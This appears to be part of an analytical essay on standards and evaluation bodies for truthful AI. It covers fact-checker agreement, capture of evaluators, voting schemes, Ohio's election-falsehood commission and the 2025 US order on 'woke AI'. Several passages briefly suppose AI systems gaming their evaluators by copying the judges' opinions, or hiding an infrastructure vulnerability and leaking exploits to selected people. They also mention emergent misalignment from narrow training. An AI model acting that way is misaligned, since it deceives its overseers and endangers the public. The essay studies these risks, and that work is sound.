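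| Weight on the strict reading | Accuracy score | Verdict | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | Negligent falsehood | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | Acceptable | 0.005 |

Severity here is (1 − accuracy)^*a*, with *a* = 4 as in the draft scoring method described earlier. The first evaluator's severity score for the statement is therefore about seventy times the second's.

The evaluators agree about everything that happened at the protest, but the verdict changes when the weight given to the strict reading passes about 0.47. Reasonable people could easily choose 0.4 or 0.6, so an evaluator who wanted to help or hurt the developer could do so through the choice of weight, without misstating any evidence.

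Evaluators could partly remedy this by surveying listeners instead of guessing, since Evans and colleagues define the weights by what listeners would think. They would still have to decide whom to survey, because supporters and opponents of the protest might hear the sentence differently. The paper also suggests having one process interpret statements and another, independent one score them, partly so that outsiders can see which decisions were made at each step. This should also make bias harder, because an interpreter who has not seen the police report cannot easily choose the weight that produces the verdict she wants.

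The evaluators could also work out the severity of each reading first and then average. The two figures would be 0.65 and 0.16, so the first evaluator's would be only four times the second's. Or they could fail a statement only if it would fail under every reasonable weighting. The sentence about guns would then pass, but developers would have a reason to build systems that speak ambiguously.

Weighting the readings does not help when listeners learn something from the fact that a system spoke. Collman imagines a user who knows that a system says "Everything is fine" when there has been no nuclear launch and "Kittens are cute" when there has been one. If it says "Kittens are cute" on a peaceful day, it misleads the user about as badly as possible. An evaluator who scored only whether kittens are cute would miss this. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but people constantly draw conclusions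 from what a speaker chose to mention.

### PolitiFact's ratings of two presidents

The protest example is modelled on a real dispute. In July 2021 a Fox News presenter told Donald Trump that police had seized no guns at the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and he replied, "There were no guns whatsoever." PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated the statement False in *Jan. 6 defendants were armed with guns, other weapons, documents show* (Settles, 2021). It reviewed the case files of about 430 defendants and found several whom police accused of bringing firearms, including one with a loaded handgun on his hip.

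That October, President Biden said his vaccination rules would let patients be certain that health workers "cannot spread" the coronavirus to them. Jacobson (2021), in *Joe Biden overstates how well vaccines prevent person-to-person virus spread*, cited studies in which vaccination greatly reduced transmission but did not end it. PolitiFact rated Biden's statement Half True.

A reader brought up the two ratings in an online discussion with Evans and colleagues. The reader argued that both presidents had literally said that something never happened, and that both might have meant that it hardly ever did. The reader could see a case for reading both statements literally or both loosely, but no credible case for reading Trump literally and Biden loosely.

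One of the paper's authors replied that more precise rules could remove much of this subjectivity. This author would have given Biden a medium penalty and Trump a medium-to-large one, because Trump's "whatsoever" is the opposite of a caveat and stresses that the claim is meant literally. On this scale, "there were no guns" is about as bad as "cannot spread it to you", and "no guns whatsoever" is about as bad as "absolutely cannot".

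The reader objected that "cannot" is already stronger than "will not". Someone who says "I will not go to Liverpool this year" is very likely right, but "I cannot go to Liverpool this year" is false if there is a train. The author answered that people also use "cannot" as a rule of thumb, and that "absolutely cannot" is harder to interpret that way.

Both of them overlooked some context. Biden's full sentence said that patients should have "the certainty" that their carers could not infect them. "Certainty" seems to stress the literal meaning about as much as "whatsoever" does, which makes the two statements more alike. Trump was rejecting the description of the attack as an armed insurrection, so some listeners would have understood him to mean that the crowd was unarmed, and Settles also reported clubs, pepper spray and flagpoles. That context makes the statements less alike.

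Precise rules would probably help less than the author hoped, because evaluators would still have to decide how much of a conversation to consider. But the rules would help a little. If PolitiFact had published a rule about emphatic words in advance, anyone could have asked why it did not apply to "certainty".

### How often fact-checkers agree

Evans and colleagues would rather judge fact-checkers by their whole record than by a few mistakes. They compared this to prediction markets, whose supporters admit that the markets sometimes do badly and claim only that they are at least as accurate overall as other methods. But events eventually show whether a prediction was right. Fact-checkers' verdicts have no such independent test, so researchers usually measure how often fact-checkers agree with each other. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two fact-checkers can make the same mistake, but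 if they often contradicted each other, at least one of them would often be wrong.

Some of the highest rates of agreement between fact-checkers are for claims in campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from the 2008 and 2012 elections that at least two of three fact-checkers had examined. Agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of the three.

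*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) used a much larger sample. The researchers collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had apparently checked too. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. The researchers then went through the other 228 by hand:

- In 98 cases the rating systems did not match. Snopes has labels such as Satire and Miscaptioned, for instance, which PolitiFact lacks.
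- In 59 cases the two had focused on slightly different things.
- In 57 cases the claims turned out not to be quite the same.
- In 13 cases Snopes could not settle the claim and PolitiFact did.
- In one case they really contradicted each other.

The contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, who later ran for president, proposed that anyone caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. As with the guns, the disagreement was about how to read a sentence. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

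The figure of one contradiction in 749 probably overstates how closely Snopes and PolitiFact agree. The researchers decided which differences were minor, and some of those could determine whether an AI developer passes or fails a standard with a threshold. For example, Snopes rated False the claim that members of Congress had awarded themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up. The two organisations also do not work independently. In April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the claim False in an article that cited Snopes.

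*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post Fact Checker's ratings of candidates' statements in the 2016 presidential race. Only one statement in ten was checked by both. The two mostly agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but agreed less often on ambiguous statements.

Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017), a post on an economics blog, quotes an earlier draft in which Lim measured the overall agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

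κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lim's figure was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. If two raters would agree on half the statements by chance, a score of 0.52 means they agreed on 76% of them. The draft called 0.52 much lower than social scientists accept when they classify data, though the published abstract is milder.

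*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in the same two fact-checkers' work on Trump's statements as president. The two agreed almost completely about whether a statement was true or false, but only moderately about how deceptive it was. The statements they checked also overlapped far more than in Lim's sample, with the Post covering 77.4% of those that PolitiFact checked.

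Whole articles seem harder to judge than single claims. The Patriot Post (2024), a conservative opinion site, cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 207 articles and agreed unanimously on only 49.3% of them. Their multi-rater kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.38.

Agreement among fact-checkers also depends on the subject. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* summarises a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues, which found that three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Fact-checkers would presumably disagree about the minimum wage too.

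On the whole, these results support a standard that penalises only clear falsehoods, because fact-checkers mostly agree about those. They give much less support to a standard that tries to measure small differences in accuracy. Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise steeply with severity, so most of the punishment should fall on statements where agreement is high. But the severity score depends on how evaluators read a statement, and an evaluator who insists on the strict reading can make a doubtful case look like a clear falsehood.

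### Whether the checkers are biased

Fact-checkers could agree with each other and still be biased if they all leaned the same way. Graham (2025), in *Weaponized fact checkers*, rejects PolitiFact's claim that it chooses targets without regard to party, and complains that it has published 1,124 checks of Trump. PolitiFact has said that it tries to pick statements from all sides, without keeping count, but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements.

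The count cannot settle this argument. Suppose one politician tells 1,000 falsehoods and fact-checkers examine 100 of them, while another tells 50 and they examine 20. The first receives five times as many checks, but each of the second's falsehoods is four times as likely to be checked. To measure selection bias, a researcher would need a list of everything both politicians said and would have to judge each statement without relying on the fact-checkers.

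The share of false ratings is no better a measure. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* found that Snopes rated 28.65% of the claims it checked True or Mostly True, while PolitiFact rated 10.95% that way. The difference may only mean Snopes checks more claims that look likely to be true.

These figures don't measure whether fact-checkers rate one party more harshly than the other for the same offence. The Trump and Biden ratings are a single pair, and a motivated reader might find another pair that suggests the opposite.

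An AI evaluation body could test itself for bias more easily than a newspaper can. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has reported any. Examining a random sample would keep the evaluators from concentrating on statements that embarrassed one side. They could also give their judges pairs of statements identical except for the politician or party, and publish how often the verdicts differed. Random samples would not help an adjudicator who acted only on complaints, since complainants would choose the cases.

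Raters' judgement can also change over time. Poynter (2017), which covers journalism, called rating a statement "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' judgement might gradually shift, as that of Supreme Court justices may. An evaluation body could check for such a shift by mixing old, undated statements into its current work.

### AI systems as judges

Human panels could examine only a tiny fraction of AI systems' statements, so Evans and colleagues imagine several tiers of evaluation. Cheap public software could check any mildly suspicious statement. A fuller investigation would follow if the software's result was very uncertain or if someone, such as the company that deployed the system, was willing to pay for it. The top tier could use panels of experts, or juries of ordinary people with enough time to study the issue. According to The Patriot Post, the study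 by Allen and colleagues found that small, politically balanced groups of laypeople could do as well as professional fact-checkers, which gives some support for using juries.

Under this arrangement, software would produce most verdicts by predicting what the full investigation would conclude. If the top tier were trustworthy and the software predicted its conclusions well, people would have good reason to trust the lower tiers too. But any slant at the top would carry over into a huge number of verdicts that no human had reviewed.

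A good average score would not show that an AI judge was fit for this work. Suppose 95% of the claims it sees are uncontroversial and it gets 98% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the disputed ones right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 96%, even though it does only a little better than a coin flip on disputed claims. The same problem affects the demand to see a fact-checker's whole record, easy statements included. The whole record is the right measure of whether the fact-checker is useful, but a critic who fears political bias needs to see its record on political claims separately.

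Influencing people does not make an AI judge accurate either. After Meta dropped its independent fact-checkers in January 2025, LSE USAPP (2025), the London School of Economics' blog on American politics, considered whether AI fact-checks could reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation. A change in readers' behaviour would show that the fact-checks have influence, but the British persuasion experiment described earlier suggests that a model can gain influence while losing accuracy.

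### Truth and what the judge believes

Collman argues that the word "truthful" hides a basic limit on any standard. An evaluation body can compare a statement only with its own best estimate of the truth, so it measures whether the system is credible to that body. The people who write a standard can therefore enforce only credibility, even though they aim at truthfulness. He would call systems that pass "credible AI" and thinks this name might attract less misplaced trust, though he accepts that this is an empirical question.

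The distinction matters because developers will train their systems to meet whatever the evaluators measure. Suppose the evaluators are right about 95% of claims. A system that always stated the truth would contradict them on the other 5% and risk a penalty each time, whereas a system that copied their opinions would never be penalized. A developer that cared only about its certificate would prefer the second system. Evans and colleagues mention a cruder version of the problem. If evaluators count falsehoods as a share of all claims, a system can improve its score by adding many obvious truths.

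Collman worries most about what he calls cherished illusions, false beliefs that nearly everyone holds and badly wants to keep. He doubts that a company facing a public outcry would stand by an AI system that contradicted one. The damage might also spread to answers about related facts. If a country refuses to believe that its army once massacred a village, for example, and its AI systems have to be consistent, they must also give false answers about the village's burial records and its sudden fall in population. If they don't have to be consistent, users will find the records and notice that the official answer cannot be right. Collman expects people to find such inconsistency unacceptable too, because allowing it amounts to admitting that the belief is false.

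This is a good argument against taking a certificate as proof of truth, but it does not show that evaluators are useless. Courts and scientific journals also have only their best estimates. Evaluators are more trustworthy when their errors are easy to detect. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days when a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, and anyone can check whether it does. Evans and colleagues suggest testing AI systems for this property, called calibration. They also suggest that evaluators could use prediction market prices as a trusted source and reopen old verdicts when the prices moved.

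Credibility and truth are therefore unlikely to diverge much on questions that events will settle, such as next month's unemployment figure, but they can diverge on questions about the distant past or about causes. If an evaluator is wrong about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminated ten years ago, no single event will reveal the mistake.

### Judging a system that knows more

The argument so far assumes that evaluators know at least as much as the system they are judging. If the system knows more, it will make claims that they cannot verify. They can penalise those claims, which deprives users of the system's superior knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. This was hardly a problem in 2021, but AI systems have since overtaken specialists on some questions, particularly in mathematics.

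Mathematics also shows that an evaluator can sometimes manage with less knowledge. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so the evaluator does not have to understand how the system found it. In other cases, checking can be slower and more expensive than producing the answer. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins quickly, but scientists have to run a laboratory experiment to test a prediction. Evans and colleagues think evaluators could afford such checks if they needed to check only a small fraction of what AI systems say.

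Many claims cannot be settled by a formal proof or a decisive experiment. Evans and colleagues compare the evaluators' position to that of a hunter-gatherer who hears that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They think it very unclear whether a system trained to answer truthfully where humans can check would also be truthful where they cannot, though this is the simplest hope. The two fallbacks mentioned earlier also have difficulties. Checking how developers trained a system helps only if some training method is known to produce truthful systems, and using trusted AI systems as judges requires some way of deciding which ones to trust.

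Another approach is to have AI systems debate each other while a less knowledgeable human picks the winner. The reader who complained about PolitiFact doubted this too, saying that Ought, a research organisation that had worked on the idea, found it very hard to get at the truth when the debaters were not aiming for it.

Evans and colleagues write that it would be "cause for extreme concern" if no method worked in time. An honest evaluation body could respond by refusing to certify systems on subjects where it could not check their answers. It would then lose some influence, because those are the subjects on which people most need outside checking.

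## Whether accountability and several judges prevent capture

A captured evaluation body might certify answers it could not check, which an honest body would refuse to do, or it might fail true answers that embarrassed the people who controlled it. Evans and colleagues leave most of the design of these bodies to later research, but they suggest several safeguards against different failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets |
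|---|---|
| A right to present evidence for a challenged statement | Evaluators who overlook facts in the system's favour |
| Published reasoning | Bias that outsiders cannot see |
| Provisional verdicts | A doubtful ruling that silences a true claim for good |
| Continuous re-evaluation | Ossification, when verdicts outlast the evidence |
| Evidence over precedent | Slanted early verdicts that later judges copy |
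| Separate certifiers and adjudicators | One group controlling both the tests and the rulings |
| Several bodies | One captured body deciding for everybody |
| Decentralised bodies | Pressure on a few judges whom everyone can identify |

### How the safeguards could fail

The right to present evidence would belong to the AI system and the people associated with it. This should work well for claims about hats, because the shop knows its products and wants to keep selling them. It should work less well when the developer has no stake in the statement. If an adjudicator objects to what an assistant said about a famine in the 1930s, the developer could spend months collecting evidence, but it would probably find it easier to retrain the assistant not to discuss famines. The historian whose work the assistant was repeating might be glad to defend the statement, but she would need her own right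 to present evidence.

Evans and colleagues want evaluators to explain at least some decisions in great detail and to publish as much of the exchange as possible. Thorough reports are expensive, so they would mostly come from the rare full investigations. A captured body could decide sensitive cases in the lower tiers, where software produces a score and nobody has to write down a reason. Giving a random sample of those verdicts a full public review would make this riskier for the body.

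The proposal to re-evaluate verdicts even when no new case comes up is a good one. Developers will train their systems not to repeat a penalized claim, so the evaluators may never have occasion to notice that they were wrong about it. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also reverse a penalty if the claim turned out to be true. An AI system might even say that the evaluators would probably judge its next statement false, and that it was making the statement so that they could reassess it. An AI research assistant might do this occasionally, but an AI sales assistant seems unlikely to.

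Courts follow precedent partly to restrain new judges, and an adjudicator that prefers evidence to precedent loses some of that restraint. If a government replaces the panel after an election, and the new panel is free to reopen any verdict, the panel can undo its predecessors' work within weeks and explain that it has looked at the evidence again. Reformers can use the same freedom to repair a captured body quickly. Requiring new evidence before a panel could reopen a verdict would slow down both capture and repair. Evans and colleagues would allow evaluators to reconsider old evidence too, which helps when the first panel reasoned badly.

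A body's internal rules do little once the wrong people are applying them, so someone outside has to notice. Evans and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could test AI systems already in use, try to make them say false things, and publish the results, much as consumer groups test products. Many of these tests need only an ordinary user's access, so the testers would not need permission. The paper proposes the tests as a check on AI systems, but they could also check the evaluators. If testers kept finding that certified systems repeated one party's falsehoods and not the other's, people would have good reason to suspect the certifier.

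### The argument over decentralised judges

Evans and colleagues also suggest modelling evaluation bodies on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. These might be harder to capture because they depend on many people, who live in different places and are often hard to identify.

When the paper appeared online in 2021, one commenter thought this too optimistic. Open-source projects and prediction markets mostly deal with questions whose answers become clear fairly soon. People can run a program to see whether it works, and a market on an election pays out after the count. Neither is much help with questions such as why one group of people does better than another. Wikipedia and academia do take on such questions, and both attract widespread complaints of left-wing bias. The commenter argued that where feedback is slow, we know very little about how to keep any judge,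 decentralised or not, from political capture.

One of the paper's authors mostly accepted this and admitted that the word "might" had been "doing a lot of work" in the passage, but thought that some academic disciplines track the truth fairly well on complex subjects, despite the complaints. Geology is a reasonable example. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until surveys of the sea floor produced better evidence in the 1960s. A decentralised profession corrected its mistake without quick feedback, though this took about fifty years and no political party cared much about the answer.

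In *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, Evans told the same commenter that capture is a matter of degree. For any method of judging truth, we can ask what percentage of its answers are wrong because of bias. Evans expected some methods to do much better than others, and wanted people to measure this before designing evaluators for AI. He also thought AI systems could help users see past a bias. A user could ask whether a question was controversial, what the best opposing argument was, or how the system would bet on a concrete version of the question. But he conceded that some people would not ask, that the systems might not be clever enough to answer well, and that the same bias might affect those answers too.

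The commenter replied with the worry described earlier, that a system trained to satisfy a politically biased judge is very likely no longer trying to tell the truth. Such a system might answer nearly every question well and still, for example, hide a weakness in software that runs public infrastructure, then tell selected people how to exploit it.

If that is correct, the percentage that Evans wanted to measure could be badly misleading, because a judge with only 1% of its verdicts slanted might still produce dangerous systems. But "very likely" seems too strong. A system rewarded for accuracy on a hundred subjects and for the party line on one might learn only an exception, as people who live under censorship often do. The emergent misalignment experiments mentioned earlier are a reason not to count on that, because training on one narrow task led to much broader misbehaviour.

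Kokotajlo was among the early readers who thought that nearly every influential evaluation body was already captured to some degree. He considered Wikipedia the standout exception, but thought even it was more captured than people realize. He still wanted several bodies, hoping that one would escape capture.

### Five judges and one government

Evans and colleagues note that having many bodies makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one of them. Kokotajlo asked why they focused on that risk rather than the chance that at least one would stay free.

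Suppose there are five bodies and each has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The figure is invented. Then:

- the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%;
- the chance that at least one is free is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

So both sides are right. With a single body the two chances would be 30% and 70%, and adding four more raises them both. Which one matters depends on how the verdicts combine. Suppose, to keep things simple, that free bodies are always right and captured ones all push the same way:

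| Approval a statement needs | Chance that captured bodies can block a true statement | Chance that captured bodies can pass a false one |
|---|---|---|
| All five bodies | 83% | 0.2% |
| At least three | 16% | 16% |
| Any one | 0.2% | 83% |

The last rule suits someone who mainly fears a Ministry of Truth, because a censor would have to capture all five bodies to suppress anything. But a company that wanted its sales assistant to lie would need only one corrupt body. A majority vote cuts both risks to about half their level with a single judge.

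Separating certifiers from adjudicators works like the first rule if a system has to satisfy both. With the same 30% chance for each, a false claim can get past both only 9% of the time, but at least one of them could block a true claim 51% of the time. The separation therefore protects people from official falsehoods better than it protects unpopular truths. The two might also contradict each other in public, which would alert people that something was wrong.

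The numbers change if Kokotajlo is right about existing institutions. If each body has a 70% chance of capture, a majority of the five will be captured about 84% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single judge. But at least one of the five will be free of capture 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge. Someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should therefore want many judges, without having them decide by majority vote.

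All of this assumes that the risks to each body are independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that one government takes over all five bodies together, and that otherwise each still faces its own 30% risk. The chance that all five are captured rises from about 0.24% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵, or about 10.2%, 42 times as high. Adding more bodies would hardly help. Even with a hundred, the chance would still be 10%, because the government could take over all of them together.

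A government could capture several judges at once if it appointed, paid or licensed them. The regulatory market that Evans and colleagues describe has this weakness, because the agency that authorised the competing private regulators could withdraw its permission from any whose verdicts it disliked. Judges could also share a weakness without government involvement if they all relied on the same company's AI model to assess statements. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem when they discuss pooling the judgements of many AI supervisors. Many individual biases should cancel out, but only if the supervisors are independent and do not collude, and errors common to all of them would remain.

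On the other hand, rival interests can keep each other from gaining control. Suppose two parties are equally good at capturing judges, so that each party has a 15% chance of capturing any one of the five independent bodies. The chance that one party controls a majority is then only about 5%, down from 16% when the same party controlled every captured body. A body's designers can aim for this kind of rivalry by giving the opposing parties seats on it.

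### Letting people choose their judge

Another commenter argued that the paper's proposal would really regulate agreement with the majority, and that a sixteenth-century society using the same methods would get an AI system that recommended leeches for a fever. The commenter proposed evaluation bodies for the whole range of human beliefs, so that a certificate would show whose views a system matched.

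Kokotajlo replied that he feared an internet split between rival ideologies. He thought several regimes of censorship and propaganda would be better than one, but ideally there would be none. Evans answered that people could opt in to standards and choose among competing bodies. The standards could also vary by use. An AI system that helps assess the safety of nuclear weapons needs a stricter and more conservative standard than one that teaches children a foreign language or helps philosophers with thought experiments.

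Opt-in standards are a good answer to the fear of direct censorship. A captured body cannot silence an AI system if its users can ignore that body, and a government that takes over one judge does not control the others. Opt-in standards are a weaker answer to Kokotajlo's concern, because the split he feared could happen without any government involvement. People may well choose judges of political claims that agree with them, and bodies competing for their business will have reason to give them the verdicts they want.

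It also matters who opts in. In the hat example, the shop, or perhaps the app store that carries its assistant, chooses the certifier for the shopper. An employer might choose for all its staff. If one certifier came to dominate that way, most people would have as little choice as they would under a law.

Competition between ideological certifiers might be useful when they agree. If a conservative body and a progressive body both pass the same statement, their agreement is better evidence that it is true than either certificate alone, for the same reason that rival parties are unlikely to form a captured majority. Customers could get some of the benefit of a common standard by looking for systems that both bodies had certified. These systems would presumably be cautious about politics and reliable on most other subjects.

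### The Ohio Elections Commission

Until 2014, Ohio had an official body that ruled on whether campaign statements were false. It had several of the protections that people recommend for a truth body, and its subject was controversial.

The Ohio Elections Commission had seven members. The governor appointed three Democrats and three Republicans from names that their parties in the legislature put forward, and those six chose a seventh who belonged to neither party. The law covered a false statement about a candidate only if the speaker meant it to affect the election and either knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The commission could find a violation only on "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. It could then refer the speaker to a prosecutor, and a first conviction carried up to six months in prison. A speaker could appeal the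 commission's final decision to a state court.

This required more proof than the *Truthful AI* standard, which applies regardless of what the speaker knew. The process was also fast, at least on paper. When someone complained shortly before an election, a panel of at least three commissioners was supposed to meet within days to decide whether there was probable cause, or enough evidence to proceed. If there was, a full hearing was due within ten working days.

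In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard saying that Steve Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for President Obama's health care law, and whether the claim was false depended largely on what counts as funding. Driehaus's lawyer threatened the billboard company with legal action, and it refused to put up the advertisement. Driehaus then complained to the commission, and a panel voted two to one that there was probable cause. His lawyers demanded testimony from the group's officials and its communications with allies and members of Congress. Both sides agreed to postpone the full hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the statement was false.

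The group challenged the law in court, along with another organisation that said it had kept quiet about the same vote for fear of a complaint. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, that the challenge could go ahead. The Court noted that the state did not deny the challengers' figure of 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year. It also quoted Ohio's attorney general, who had warned that a complainant could gain a campaign advantage "without ever having to prove the falsity of a statement".

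That September a federal judge struck the law down, writing that "in a democracy, the voters should decide" what is true in politics. In February 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law was unconstitutional. It accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law served that interest badly, for several reasons:

- A final ruling might not come until after the election.
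- Nothing screened out frivolous complaints before the first hearing.
- The law covered false statements even about trivial matters.
- It applied to companies that merely carried the message, such as the billboard company.

None of these courts found that a party had captured the commission. The balanced membership may well have prevented that, though the courts had no need to decide. But a candidate could hurt an opponent without capturing the commission, by filing a complaint at the right time. A deadline for ruling seemed a sensible remedy in the CBS dispute, where a hostile official kept a complaint open. Ohio had deadlines, but the group still did not get a verdict before people voted. A rule that complainants must produce solid evidence before anyone has to respond might have helped more.

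Outside review worked, but slowly. An earlier appeals court ruling upheld most of the law in 1991, so it stayed in force for more than two decades after a serious challenge. The courts struck it down partly because *Alvarez* had changed how they judged laws against lying.

An AI evaluation body would not necessarily have the same problem. Ohio's law restricted people's political speech during campaigns, when a week's delay can make a verdict useless, whereas a dispute about a product such as a hat can usually wait. But if an AI system answered voters' questions in October, the timing would be much the same, and candidates would have the same reason to complain about its answers.

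Ohio's procedures would also be hard to copy. Seven commissioners could hold hearings on 80 complaints a year. If AI systems gave a billion answers a day and users challenged one in a million, there would be 1,000 complaints every day, over twelve times what Ohio received in a busy year. Software would have to handle almost all of them, without hearings or a balanced panel.

Developers might also be less willing to fight. The Susan B. Anthony List believed in its message and spent more than five years in court defending its right to spread it. The billboard company gave in after a lawyer's letter, because it could put up other advertisements instead. On most political questions, an AI developer is in the billboard company's position. It could appeal against a bad verdict, but it could also train its system to say nothing about the candidate, and then courts would have no case to correct.

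## What governments have done when they set truth rules for AI

Ohio's commission ruled on what people said in campaigns. Since then, officials in China and the United States have written rules about the truth of AI output. None follows the design in *Truthful AI*, but they give some evidence of what governments ask for when they write truth rules.

### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of sale

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is quite close to what Evans and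 colleagues wanted, except that it lacks a test of negligence.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

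DEI is the only dogma the order names. Its opening section describes DEI as a threat to reliable AI and counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. But researchers debate whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Under the *Truthful AI* standard, a system could take either side with a suitable caveat, while an official who took the order's opening literally could treat one side as a product defect. The opening only explains the order's purpose, though, and the binding instructions are milder.

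Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If a model breaks them and the vendor does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The order does not provide a similar disclosure option for the truth-seeking principle.

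The administration argues that agencies need reliable answers and that ideology can make them unreliable. The order gives three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

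Only the first of the administration's three examples shows a model getting facts wrong, and it involved pictures, whereas the order covers models that produce text. Google's executives apologised for that failure, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), and the company said it had overcorrected for diversity. The second example shows unequal treatment, and the third shows a strange moral judgment.

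Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the order "pretty light touch", WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* reported. He said it does not ban ideological agendas and only asks companies to disclose deliberate steering. He is right about the neutrality principle, but an official who thinks an answer is false can still invoke the truth-seeking principle, regardless of what the company has disclosed.

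Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, thought the order would push companies to censor themselves to keep federal money. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of several AI companies that July. He argued that using political power to change their chatbots' answers would be dangerous and unconstitutional even if the complaints of bias were accurate.

The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, makes the most detailed case against the order in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025). It expects the effects to reach the public because companies build their consumer products on the same models they sell to agencies. It worries more about training that makes a model sound neutral while favouring the government's view than about filters that block a subject, because users notice filters. It also fears that the administration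 will threaten a company's contracts after one offensive answer goes viral.

The part about consumer products is plausible but uncertain. A company could sell the government a separate version, and one technologist who advises the United Nations expected some to offer "anti-woke" chatbots for that purpose. The Brennan Center itself acknowledges that companies might change their publicity and leave their models mostly unchanged. OpenAI first responded that its work to make ChatGPT objective already met the order's requirements.

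Who wrote the order also matters, because the objection is partly about who will control a truth rule. David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, publicly credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke". Rufo added that he had helped to identify DEI in the written principles that companies give their models. Critics of truth bodies expect people with a stake in the dispute to capture them over time. In this case, a campaigner with a strong view took part in the drafting and helped decide what counted as a departure from truth and neutrality.

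### The guidance and the case of Grok

In December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the budget office's director issued instructions to agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Vought told them to put the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. He also told them to change existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The instructions expire after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

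Agencies check compliance mostly by collecting documents. Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use rules, a summary of how the model works and was evaluated, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can also ask how the developer instructed the model to handle disputed questions, and request the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. It can ask about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations, which would include those of an American state.

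Vought's memo contains no procedure for deciding whether a particular answer is true. It therefore lacks the most obvious feature of a Ministry of Truth, an official whose job is to rule on what is true. But agencies must give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles, and somebody has to decide whether a reported answer does. A vendor that disputes the decision has no published standard of evidence to cite.

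The best information about enforcement concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic tirades. Days later, shortly before Trump signed the order, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In September, xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) describes how her organisation and others complained to the budget office that Grok broke the order. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of late March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration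 had imposed no such consequences and was expanding its use of Grok.

If the order were mainly about accuracy, Holocaust denial would be an easy place to start enforcing it, since historians have settled the question as firmly as any. The inaction looks like selective enforcement, but it could also be ordinary laxity. Hickok mentions no rival company that lost a contract for a lesser offence, so the government may not be enforcing the rule against anyone. Some of Grok's military use may also fall outside the guidance, which encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to.

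### Consumer law and the ranking of presidents

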